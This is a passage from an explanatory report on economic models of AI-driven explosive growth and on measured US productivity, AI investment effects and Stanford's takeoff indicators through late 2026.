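These are growth rates at a single moment. The estimate leaves out some of the feedback in the simulation, such as faster progress in ordinary technology and investment in ordinary machines, which would raise growth. In either row, growth would be clearly abnormal for several years before the singularity.

The two rows nevertheless give different results on Christiano's four-year test. In the four years before output first doubles within one year, it grows by a factor of about 2.0 in the first row, which just passes, and about 1.5 in the second, which fails. Even in the second row, growth is 7% about five years before the singularity.

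All of this assumes there are no bottlenecks. In the simulation, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, so even a small share of automated tasks can raise output without limit. At an elasticity of 0.5, under the bottleneck formula, the total gain from making 5% of tasks free is at most about 11%, however much AI labour there is. Over six years, that adds less than 2 percentage points a year to growth. Growth never explodes unless AI keeps taking over more tasks.

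Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks important, although fast enough automation can overcome them. If the elasticity is 0.5 and machines are plentiful, automating a tenth of the remaining human tasks every year would keep output growing at about 20% a year. So the six-year date is best read as an example of how strong the feedback could be if nothing held it back.

### Growth when investors can see what is coming

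Ege Erdil and others at Epoch AI built a model of the world economy in which investors decide how much to spend on AI. *GATE* (2025) describes how it works:

1. Investment pays for computer chips, data centres and research into better hardware and software. The model combines these into "effective compute", the amount of computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.
2. More effective compute lets developers train AI that can do more kinds of work, and run more copies of it.
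3. Automation raises output, which pays for more investment.

In the GATE model, an imaginary planner makes all the decisions, aiming to give people as much consumption as possible over time. The planner knows in advance how much automation each investment will bring. With the standard settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*. World output then grows by 23% in 2027, a rate Epoch AI calls extremely unlikely.

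Early acceleration is more likely in GATE than it would be with cautious investors, largely because the model's planner has perfect knowledge. Expectations alone can cause a huge investment boom years before AI can do most jobs, which brings growth forward. Real investors do not know whether a trillion dollars of chips will automate most office work or very little, so they wait for evidence.

Epoch AI offers three optional additions that slow growth. The first makes investors uncertain about what AI will be able to do. The second lets AI companies keep only part of the value of their research, so they invest less in it. The third makes it harder for workers to move to other jobs once AI has taken over their tasks. In its most severe form, those workers leave the labour force permanently.

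Some of GATE's other simplifications push its results up, and others push them down. It treats AI software as a perfect substitute for people in every task, although many tasks also need robots, and it ignores possible shortages of training data. It also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI. Including that progress would often lead to unlimited growth, which the method cannot handle, so the model partly rules out a singularity by design.

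Users can change how much extra computing power separates AI that automates the first tasks from AI that automates the last. Automation happens suddenly once it begins if this gap is small, but is spread over decades if it is large. Nobody knows the right value, though it largely determines whether growth accelerates early or late.

Davidson had used a similar measure in a 2023 model of AI takeoff, which estimated the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that getting from the first to the second would take about 10,000 times more effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, that would take four years, but AI would speed up its own development, so his median estimate was about three years. He gave roughly a 25% chance that it would take less than one year and a 20% chance that it would take more than ten.

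These figures describe what AI could do, not what companies would be using it for. If the transition took ten years, output would probably rise well before the end. Companies would have little time to deploy the weaker systems in a transition of less than a year, so most of the extra growth would come after AI could do everything. Under Davidson's range, growth could therefore speed up either early or late.

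### Why the simulations disagree

The next table compares growth before the peak or singularity in the simulations that have one. It extends the published growth rates for Jones and Tonetti's faster path using the simplest singularity formula. It uses the simplified extreme path with a peak in 2030 for Korinek and colleagues, and the two rough estimates above for Davidson and colleagues.

| Simulation | 10 years before | 5 years | 3 years | 1 year |
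|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, fast path (singularity around 2060) | 19% | 38% | 64% | 190% |
| Davidson and colleagues, AI labour first grows tenfold a year | – | 11% | 17% | 44% |
| Davidson and colleagues, AI labour first grows threefold a year | – | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme (peak of 22% in 2030) | 2% | 2.5% | 7% | 19% |

Growth is highest at each interval on Jones and Tonetti's path because automation there has been spreading through the economy for more than a century. Ten years before the singularity, machines already do a large share of all work, so further improvements raise total output a great deal. Davidson and colleagues' path reaches a singularity with only 5% of ordinary tasks automated. AI labour has to multiply enormously before such a small share of tasks can double output, so most of the extra growth comes later.

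The sharpest disagreement is between the two groups that include Korinek. In the extreme scenario for 2030, AI does 30% of the work that people used to do, nine-tenths of it without them. That automates 27% of work, about twice the 13% that Davidson and colleagues consider enough for explosive growth. Yet growth in the scenario peaks and then falls. The difference comes mainly from assumptions about how easily tasks can replace one another (the elasticity) and whether faster growth leads to better AI. The 13% threshold assumes an elasticity of 1 and strong feedback in research, while the scenario assumes an elasticity of 0.5 and very little feedback.

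Jones and Tonetti's evidence that computers' share of income fell as computers became plentiful supports an elasticity below 1. The evidence on research feedback is weaker, because AI has only recently begun to do research. The scenarios almost certainly include too little of this feedback, since they leave some of it out. More realistic growth rates probably lie between those of the two models, which are far apart. If elasticities are low, strong research feedback could make AI much more capable for years while raising output only slowly.

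Simulations that vary many assumptions at once also give very uneven results. RAND, an American research organisation, compared an economy where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. Full replacement added a median of 2.6 percentage points to annual growth, but a minority of runs produced much larger gains, which raised the average to 3.8. RAND treats its results as an upper bound because the simulations assume that developers make very advanced AI safe and deploy it successfully.

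## AI's measured effect on growth so far

AI can raise measured output in two ways. First, building data centres and making chips counts towards GDP, whether or not the computers turn out to be useful. This raises growth only while spending keeps rising. If companies spent the same amount every year, GDP would stay higher but grow no faster. Second, AI may raise productivity by helping the people who use it produce more per hour.

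### Output and productivity up to late 2026

World growth, still a little over 3% a year, shows little sign of either effect. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that labour productivity, or output per hour, in businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026. That was the highest rate since 2020 and faster than the 4.3% that BEA reports for GDP. Output also grew by 4.9%, while hours worked did not change. The bureau's first estimate for the quarter was 3.6%.

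Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, so it grew at an average annual rate of only about 1.6% in the three quarters before the strong quarter.

The next table compares this with earlier periods. The figure for 1995–2004, the years of the internet boom, comes from a 2026 essay by the economist Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. The others come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

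| Period | Growth of US labour productivity per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–2026 | 2.2% |
| 1995–2004 | nearly 3.0% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| 2019–2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

U.S. productivity has grown about 0.8 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle. If that lasted ten years, Americans would produce about 8% more per hour than they would have at the old rate. But this has only brought productivity growth back to its average since 1947.

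Economists disagree about whether TFP has improved too. Syverson finds the same pattern in TFP as in labour productivity. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that finds underlying gains close to zero after removing the effect of investment. A modest increase in equipment could produce an improvement of this size. If capital owners receive a third of income, raising the growth of capital per hour worked by 2.4 percentage points a year adds 0.8 points to labour productivity growth with no change in TFP. If the San Francisco research is right, part of the productivity pickup comes from the investment boom.

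### Spending on data centres and chips

The most careful estimate of the investment effect comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, begins with the spending and then works out how much of it adds to American output:

1. Companies spend about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them, or 2.5% of US GDP. About 1.3% of GDP is above the trend of 2015–2022, and Furman counts this part as the boom.
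2. He assumes that the United States imports 75% of the extra purchases. The share is close to 90% for computers and 80% for communications equipment, but only about 10% for construction.
3. GDP measures what a country produces. An imported server that costs $100 adds $100 to investment, but statisticians also subtract $100 for imports, so GDP stays the same. Only the domestic quarter of the spending counts directly, which is about 0.3% of GDP.

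Furman then simulated the boom in FRB/US, a model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. The model includes indirect effects that raise GDP, such as construction workers spending their wages, and others that lower it, such as the Federal Reserve raising interest rates to keep the economy from overheating, which reduces housebuilding. These effects roughly cancel in the simulation, and GDP in the third quarter of 2026 is about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom. Including the rise in AI share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to about 0.6%.

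These figures describe the level of GDP, not its yearly growth. The boom began in mid-2024, so even the larger figure amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. If spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, the pace Furman expects for the end of 2026, the effect of data centres alone rises to only 0.45% of GDP by the end of 2028. If spending keeps growing by half a percent of GDP every year, the effect reaches 0.7%. If the boom ended and the share price gains were lost, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second.

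The true effects could be larger. Furman, in *What If?*, warns that the FRB/US model tends to show small responses, partly because economists estimated it on data from calmer times. He also leaves out any productivity gain from the new computers. The boom itself may continue. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* presents a projection that the buildout will cost an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than past booms in railways, motorways or telecommunications.

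Imports don't have to be subtracted when measuring the effect on GWP, because a memory chip that South Korea sells to an American data centre counts towards South Korea's GDP. The United States produces about a quarter of GWP at market exchange rates, so extra spending of 1.3% of US GDP is worth about 0.3% of GWP. Spread over the time since mid-2024, this adds roughly 0.15 percentage points a year to world growth. The true effect could be smaller, because some of the factories involved would otherwise have made something else, or larger, because other countries are building data centres too. An effect of this size is smaller than the usual error in the IMF's forecasts.

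### How other estimates reach a third of US growth

Some published estimates are much higher. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* article that took the one-third figure from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. The article attributes it to technology companies' spending on computing, the construction work and hiring that data centres bring, and extra shopping by households whose shares have gained value.

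A third of last year's US growth would be 0.7 percentage points, more than twice the yearly effect in Furman's simulation. Much of the gap probably comes from how the estimates treat imports and what they assume the economy would have done without AI. Michael Feroli of JPMorgan Chase objects in the same article that nobody can take out AI and leave everything else unchanged, because data centres use land, materials and builders that could have gone to other projects.

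Furman's figures are consistent with such crowding out. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% after adjusting for costs. AI may not be the main cause, because interest rates and tariffs also affect what companies build.

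The largest estimate, also from Furman and reported by The Economist, is that data centres and related investment supplied about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025. This share can be large even if AI has little effect on domestic production, because the spending includes imported equipment. If GDP grows by $100 billion in a year and data centre spending rises by $90 billion, the rise in spending equals 90% of growth. But if three-quarters of the equipment comes from abroad, American production for data centres has risen by only about $22 billion.

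In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjust for trade. These components contributed meaningfully to growth from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. But the net contribution varied widely between quarters, because imports jumped in some of them and offset much of the investment, so an estimate for a single quarter or half-year can be far from the average.

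### Why Federal Reserve economists point to earlier causes

AI's effect on productivity is harder to measure. In a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) review evidence up to about June 2026 on investment, adoption, prices, jobs and productivity. They find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Demand from data centres has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to raise overall inflation. The effect on total productivity appears small so far, and they think the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects causes that predate generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. They still consider large and lasting productivity effects likely in future.

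The Economist has compiled figures on how much Americans use generative AI. In November 2025, 41% of workers used it at work, up from 31% a year earlier, but only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. It was involved in 5.7% of all working hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024.

The main reason to doubt that AI started the productivity pickup is how early the pickup began. In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson finds that productivity has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. ChatGPT came out that November, and very few companies could have changed how they worked because of it before 2023. Syverson points out that Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic ended, which fits the timing better than AI does.

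Other explanations for the rise in productivity concern who is working and how long they have been in their jobs. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics says that many people found better jobs after the pandemic and have stayed long enough to become good at them. He also credits investment in equipment and research. The Economist adds that tighter immigration policy has removed workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is low. That raises average output per hour nationally even if the remaining workers produce no more than before.

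The timing of the pickup is strong evidence about how it began but weak evidence about why it has continued, because AI could have sustained the faster growth as other causes faded. Syverson accepts this possibility and thinks AI becomes a more plausible explanation the longer the faster growth lasts.

### Brynjolfsson's case that the payoff began in 2025

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, argued in February 2026 that AI had already begun to raise productivity (*The AI productivity take-off is finally visible*, *Financial Times*). The government had just cut its estimate of the jobs Americans gained in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Brynjolfsson contrasted this with GDP growth of 3.7% in the fourth quarter (reprinted in Marginal Revolution 2026, *You see tech and AI everywhere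 but in the productivity statistics*). More output from fewer workers than expected means higher productivity. He estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the 1.4% average of the previous decade.

The GDP half of this argument soon weakened. The 3.7% was a running forecast of fourth-quarter growth based on partial data. BEA's first official estimate was 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown, and BEA has since cut it to 0.2%. Growth at an annual rate of 0.2% instead of 3.7% lowers fourth-quarter output by about 0.9%, but average output for 2025 by only about 0.2%. The revision therefore weakens the case for a surge in late 2025 more than it weakens the estimate for the full year.

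The jobs half of Brynjolfsson's estimate held up. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for hours worked in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 but did not change output, which raised measured productivity. Its full-year results, reprinted in Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, show that average productivity in 2025 was 2.2% higher than in 2024, well below Brynjolfsson's estimate. Productivity in the fourth quarter was 2.8% higher than a year before, slightly above his estimate. If BEA's later cuts to fourth-quarter GDP fell entirely on business output, they would lower the 2.8% to about 2.4%.

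None of these figures shows that AI is the cause. The Decoder objected that the data are noisy and that spending on AI infrastructure, rather than the use of AI, could explain the growth in GDP. It also pointed out that Brynjolfsson had co-founded an AI consulting firm. The Economist found nothing unusual in the gap between growth in output and in jobs, which has been at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950.

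Some evidence from the industries closest to AI supports Brynjolfsson's side. Ma quotes an economist at the research firm Capital Economics, who noted that information and communication companies produced more in the third quarter of 2025 with fewer employees. The economist attributed earlier job cuts in these industries to overhiring during the pandemic, but thought that cuts during a boom pointed to AI.

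Brynjolfsson said it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend. Productivity grew 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which supports the view that the improvement is lasting but not the idea of a take-off, because growth is no faster than in 2025.

### What comparisons between industries show

If AI caused much of the pickup, productivity should have improved most in the industries that use AI most. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study, compared productivity in each industry with the share of its firms that told a Census Bureau survey they used AI. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where AI use was 10 percentage points higher. Differences in AI use could account for about 19% of the variation in productivity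 growth between industries.

The link with AI use almost disappears when the measure is each industry's contribution to the national pickup. AI use accounts for less than 3% of the variation in those contributions, because they depend on an industry's size as well as its growth. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, even though fewer manufacturers use AI. The gains were also narrow, since the industries with the lowest contributions, which together make up about 64% of the economy, added nothing on balance.

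Even the stronger result is hard to interpret as cause and effect. Çakır Melek and Miller's fitted line implies that productivity in an industry with no AI would grow only 0.8% a year. If the relationship were causal, AI would account for most productivity growth in many industries at a time when it was used in about one working hour in twenty. More likely, industries with many computers and programmers both grow quickly and adopt AI early. Soto and colleagues find that productivity grows faster in the sectors most exposed to AI, but that trends in the more and less exposed sectors have stayed fairly consistent over time. They would regard a widening gap as early evidence of an effect.

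Syverson's comparison is better suited to this problem because it uses the change in each sector's contribution between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025, which excludes any lead a sector already had. Sectors that use more AI improved more, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. It is weak partly because retail improved a great deal while using little AI. Excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson warns against dropping a sector just because it doesn't fit the pattern. Even a clearer result would not have shown that AI caused the improvement, because the second period starts well before firms began using generative AI.

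### What executives report

Surveys of firms avoid some of these problems by asking managers directly. IP Carrier's *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. TBPN Digest (2026) reports that about 70% of the firms used AI, but 80% saw no effect on their productivity. The executives used AI an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year.

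A second survey, of American executives, is somewhat more favourable. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) find that executives already report gains and expect larger ones, especially in finance and highly skilled services. The gains come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. But measured gains are smaller than those executives perceive, so their forecasts may be too high as well. Few of the firms have invested much in their own equipment, because they rent AI from the companies that run it. This makes AI harder to trace in the statistics, since the computers are counted in one industry and any benefit in another.

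### Why large gains on single tasks shrink

Experiments on individual tasks find effects many times larger. Of the studies The Economist lists, one from 2023 found that ChatGPT cut the time people needed for writing tasks by nearly 40%. Another found that consultants became 12–25% more productive on realistic assignments, and a broader review put the average gain in real workplaces at 15–30%.

Most of the difference from the national figures is dilution, because people use AI for only a small part of their work. The Economist's own estimate can be reproduced in three steps:

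1. The share of working hours that involve AI rose from 4.1% to 5.7%, an increase of 1.6 percentage points.
2. AI makes each of those hours 15–30% more productive.
3. Total productivity therefore rises by between 0.016 × 0.15 and 0.016 × 0.30, or about 0.25–0.5%.

The same calculation for all 5.7% of hours gives a total gain of 0.9–1.7% by mid-2025. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate of 1.1% from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which is within that range. Between mid-2022 and mid-2025, productivity grew by 2.2% a year instead of 1.5%, which added about 2% to output per hour. If all the time that AI saved had gone into extra output, AI could explain around half of that improvement, but not why it began.

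The Economist considers its own estimate too high because some of the time saved with AI doesn't lead to extra output. Workers may take a longer break or spend the time correcting poor AI-written text. Bottlenecks elsewhere in a firm can also limit the gain, as Soto and colleagues point out.

A large time saving on one task can translate into a small gain in national output. In a hypothetical case, a programmer writes code for two hours of an eight-hour day, and AI cuts that time by 40%. This saves 48 minutes, or 10% of the day. If half of the saved time goes to useful work, the programmer produces about 5% more. If one worker in ten gains as much, national output rises by about 0.5%.

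Experiments may also overstate AI's productivity gains in ordinary offices. Imas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that researchers often tell participants to use the tool and train them to use it well. Many employees get neither the instruction nor the training. Statistics, however, may miss real gains. Agencies often estimate service companies' output from their revenue, so if AI leads a law firm to charge less for the same contract, some of the improvement can look like lower output.

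Wider use of AI as an assistant could raise productivity a good deal further, but even if every working hour in the economy became 30% more productive, the gain would happen only once. Spread over ten years, it would add about 2.7 percentage points a year to growth. Double-digit growth would require much larger gains per task than these studies found, or AI that does the work without people. The studies mostly tested older models than those in use in late 2026, so the gains per task may already be larger.

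## Economic indicators of an approaching acceleration

Output and productivity in the United States are growing at ordinary rates, but other statistics might change first. If machines were taking over work on a large scale, their owners should receive a growing share of national income, and computers and software should make up more of companies' assets. Nordhaus and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab have each compiled a list of indicators based on expectations like these.

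### The growth model behind Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus circulated his tests as a working paper in 2015 and published them in a journal in 2021. They come from a model with two inputs: labour, which grows slowly or not at all, and information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between them:

- If it is below 1, the capital share falls towards zero, and output per person eventually stops growing.
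- If it is above 1, the capital share rises towards 100%, and growth speeds up without limit.

Once the capital share is close to 100%, and ignoring wear and tear, output grows at the rate *g* = *h* + *s*·*Y*/*K*. Here *h* is the yearly improvement in information capital, *s* is the fraction of output that people invest, and *Y*/*K* is output per unit of capital. Better machines produce more, so *Y*/*K* grows at the rate *h*, and *g* keeps rising.

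Nordhaus simulated this with a constant number of workers, information capital that improves by 10% a year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth passed 20% a year when the capital share reached about 80%, and exceeded the chart's range after about 70 years.

Nordhaus calls growth above 20% a singularity, which is a much weaker condition than infinite output. Output in this model is finite at every date and, with the same parameters, would first double within a single year roughly 20 to 25 years after growth passed 20%. The model therefore has early acceleration built in, and Nordhaus expects people to get plenty of warning before labour's share of income disappears. If the tests fail, that is evidence that no such gradual approach has begun, but much weaker evidence against late acceleration.

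### Six tests on American data

The results below come from a 2017 version of Nordhaus's paper.

| Indicator | Expected before a singularity | American data | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Estimates for 1948–2014 range from 0.66 to 1.12 | None |
| Productivity growth | Rises | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | None |
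| Capital share | Rises towards 100% | Rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital-to-output ratio | Rises faster and faster | Fell by 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | None |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Rose from about 9% in 1990 to 10% in 2012 | More than 100 years away |
| Productivity gains missing from official figures | Show up in industries that use computers | No broad improvement by 2014 | None |

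Nordhaus counted two results as weakly positive and the other four as negative or ambiguous, and concluded that the singularity was not near.

The date of 2100 comes from a simple extrapolation of the capital share, which was about 40% in 2015. If it rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would take 85 years to reach 80%, the level at which growth passed 20% in the simulation. The share of information capital grew by about 1.5% a year between 1960 and 2012, and at that rate it would take roughly 140 years to go from 10% to 80%.

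Both projections assume that the old pace continues, but that pace would change if AI began to replace workers quickly. The 80% threshold also depends on the model. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030 while growth reaches 15%. The capital share is then only 55%, but it has been rising by about four points a year, more than eight times as fast as in Nordhaus's projection.

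The test for missing productivity uses data from industries that buy computers. If statisticians underestimate how much computers have improved, an airline that buys better ones appears to carry more passengers with the same equipment, so its measured TFP rises. But Nordhaus found exceptional TFP growth only among computer and electronics makers, at almost 8% a year.

This method can't detect gains in what consumers buy directly. Nordhaus estimates that consumer spending on information technology equals about 2.5% of GDP, and that official figures understate productivity growth in that technology by at most 10 percentage points a year. He puts the resulting error in national productivity growth at 0.025 points, but 2.5% of 10 points is 0.25 points. An error that large would equal a quarter of measured TFP growth in 2000–2014, which makes it more significant than he suggests but still far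 too small to hide a singularity.

A newer gap in the statistics is about as large. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. Epoch AI thinks the gap could reach 2 points by 2028, enough to make a real acceleration look like a modest boom.

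Readers have disagreed about how much the tests prove. In the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter treats them as evidence against a singularity soon and, from economic arguments alone, would probably put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%. But the commenter trusts Nordhaus's method no more than Roodman's long-run curve, because Nordhaus uses a fairly small amount of recent data and makes strong assumptions about how technology changes.

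### How Stanford's tracker grades twelve indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a regularly updated set of indicators on 10 June 2026. Its Takeoff Tracker, since renamed the Transformation Tracker, follows 12 American data series that should rise if AI is leading to explosive growth. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains the method:

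1. The lab fits a straight-line trend to each series, typically from 1997 to 2019, and measures how far the series usually strays from it and for how long. For shares, it first converts the percentages to a scale without upper or lower limits.
2. It simulates many artificial histories with the same properties and fits a new trend to each, to allow for uncertainty about the original trend.
3. It simulates values for the years after 2019 on the assumption that the series stayed around its 2010 level.
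4. It compares the latest one-year average with these simulated values. A result at or above the 95th percentile, higher than at least 95% of the simulations, counts as strong evidence of transformation. One between the 80th and 95th counts as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence. Anything else is neutral.

| Grade on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and research as a share of companies' fixed assets |
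| Mild | Real interest rates; computing and communications equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy consumption; network-adjusted capital share in electronics; highest network-adjusted capital share in any industry |
| Contradictory | None |

At the launch in June, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab graded two indicators as strong, three as mild and seven as neutral. Only real interest rates, which could rise if investors expected faster growth, have changed grade since. The lab described them in the same words both times, as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range, so rates may have moved only slightly past the 80th percentile. In both months, the lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation.

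The third step has a large effect on the grades. For example, a share that rose by 0.3 percentage points a year before 2019 and has continued at the same pace would be almost five points above its 2010 level by 2026. If it normally fluctuates by only a point or two, the tracker would grade it as strong evidence even though the trend has not changed.

The lab chose this rule because it regards a persistent trend as evidence. The rule makes sense if automation has been building gradually for decades, as Jones and Tonetti believe. But it means that a strong grade doesn't show a change since modern AI arrived. According to the lab's notes, both indicators graded strong are continuing long upward trends.

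Some high grades would also appear by chance. If all 12 series had only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, two or three would probably receive a mild or strong grade at any given time. Six series in the tracker have such grades, which suggests that the American economy has changed since 2010, but old trends account for at least two of them.

### When machines could reproduce themselves

The tracker's most unusual indicator is the network-adjusted capital share, which follows the money spent on a product all the way down its supply chain. A simple example shows how it works:

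1. A company sells a machine for $100. It pays $30 in wages, leaves $30 for its owners and spends $40 on parts.
2. The parts maker pays $10 in wages, leaves $20 for its owners and spends $10 on metal.
3. The metal producer pays $5 in wages and leaves $5 for its owners.

In total, workers receive $45 and owners receive $55, so the network-adjusted capital share is 55%. The share calculated from the machine company's accounts alone would be 50%, because those accounts leave out how its suppliers divide their income.

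At 100%, nobody from the mine to the final factory would earn a wage. If the product were the machines that do all this work, machines could make more machines without human labour, as they do in many economic models with explosive growth.

The indicator has not moved in that direction so far. It is flat or falling slightly in electronics, and its highest value in any industry is below a peak from earlier this century.

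Prices can distort this measure because it is based on income rather than physical work. If a shortage doubled the price of the machine in the example to $200 while wages stayed the same, the share would rise from 55% to 78%, even though making the machine would take as much human work as before.

Even if machines could reproduce themselves, their owners would have to pay for it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) separates the technical ability to self-replicate from the financial ability. An economy has the financial ability when savings from machine income are enough to maintain the machines and automate further. If owners consumed most of that income, even a network-adjusted share of 100% would not bring fast growth.

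*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the same kind of supply-chain data to estimate how fast self-reproduction could be. It finds that, with today's production methods and no human labour, the American economy could double in about a year if it concentrated on making more machines. It could not start growing that fast immediately, because *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calculates that the United States now makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and raw metal, for the fastest growth. A shift towards machinery and metals could therefore be a useful early sign, although the tracker doesn't measure it. The shift might also happen first in another country, and American data would then not show it.

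### Why the capital share is hard to interpret

In many models, the capital share eventually approaches 100% if AI can do all work. *Data-Driven Automation* finds this whether tasks are easy or hard to substitute for one another. But a rise of a few percentage points is hard to interpret.

The American capital share was rising long before ChatGPT. Nordhaus's data show an upward trend since about 1990 and a steeper one since 2000. He treats the increase as an upper bound, because part of it may come from housing or measurement errors. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) treats the same objection as serious and adds markups, the amounts by which companies' prices exceed their costs. Higher rents or markups raise the capital share without any new automation.

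A blog post by econjared, *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, cites figures showing that hourly wages have risen by 3% after inflation since the end of 2019, while profits have risen by 50%. AI is unlikely to be the main cause of this gap, because people have used it for so little of their work.

Economists also disagree about whether the capital share would rise before or after output. In Jones and Tonetti's analysis, it rises first, because firms automate a task as soon as a machine costs no more than a worker. If both cost $100 a day, the switch moves $100 a day from wages to the machine's owner but adds nothing to output. The capital share may later fall while output grows, as computers' share of income has fallen since 2000.

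*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) reaches a different result by assuming that technology, not cost, limits automation. By the time a task can be automated, the machine is already much cheaper than the worker. In one example, the economy has equal amounts of capital and labour and an elasticity of 0.5. Automating the first 20% of tasks raises output by 47%, but capital owners receive only 6% of income. Automating another 30% raises output by a further 36% and increases their share to 50%. Most of the early gains go to workers because the work that only they can do becomes more valuable.

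The capital share could give some warning of an acceleration if AI replaced people mainly as its price fell, but output might rise before the capital share if AI suddenly became able to do tasks that had been impossible for machines. AI is getting cheaper and more capable, so a flat capital share would not rule out an acceleration.

### Information capital and energy as earlier signals

Companies have to build data centres before AI can do much more work, so spending on information capital should rise before output. This appears to have happened. Carollo and colleagues find a sharp increase in data centre investment but only small effects on productivity.

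A rise in information capital is still weak evidence that faster growth will follow. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) shows that computing and communications equipment fell as a share of all business equipment from 2000 to 2015, then recovered to levels last seen in the early 2000s. Explosive growth did not follow when the share was last this high, after the internet boom.

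Price changes also affect the indicator. The lab values equipment at today's prices, so if computers get cheaper, their share can fall even while companies install many more of them. Higher memory chip prices raise the share and may account for some of its recent rise.

In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) propose two more specific measures: the share of national income that goes to the owners of AI capital, and how fast the cost of renting that capital changes. A rapid fall in rental costs would show that AI was becoming cheaper to use, and could come before a rise in output. They warn that current statistics measure both badly, partly because most companies use AI through cloud services instead of owning it.

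Electricity generation could also rise early, because new data centres need power as soon as they start running. The tracker shows slightly faster growth in electricity generation and no unusual growth in total energy consumption. But electric cars and new factories use electricity too, and computing can grow much faster than its energy use. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a given amount of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s. Robots and factories can't improve their efficiency nearly that much, so energy use is a better sign of physical expansion than of progress in AI software.

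### The order in which indicators should move

| Indicator | Expected timing | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Information capital and electricity generation | Before output | An investment boom that disappoints; new sources of electricity demand |
| Real interest rates | Before output, if investors expect faster growth | Government borrowing; central bank policy |
| Network-adjusted capital share in key industries | Probably before output | Shortages; market power |
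| National capital share | Before or after output | Housing; market power |
| Capital-to-output ratio | Up first, then down | A recession; a building boom |
| TFP and labour productivity growth | With output | Investment in the case of labour productivity; people changing jobs |

The capital-to-output ratio can rise and then fall as AI speeds up growth. Suppose an economy has $300 of capital and produces $100 a year, a ratio of 3. If companies build $60 of data centres before using them, the ratio rises to 3.6. If AI later doubles output to $200 while capital grows to $400, the ratio falls to 2. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab leaves this ratio out of its tracker because it can move in either direction.

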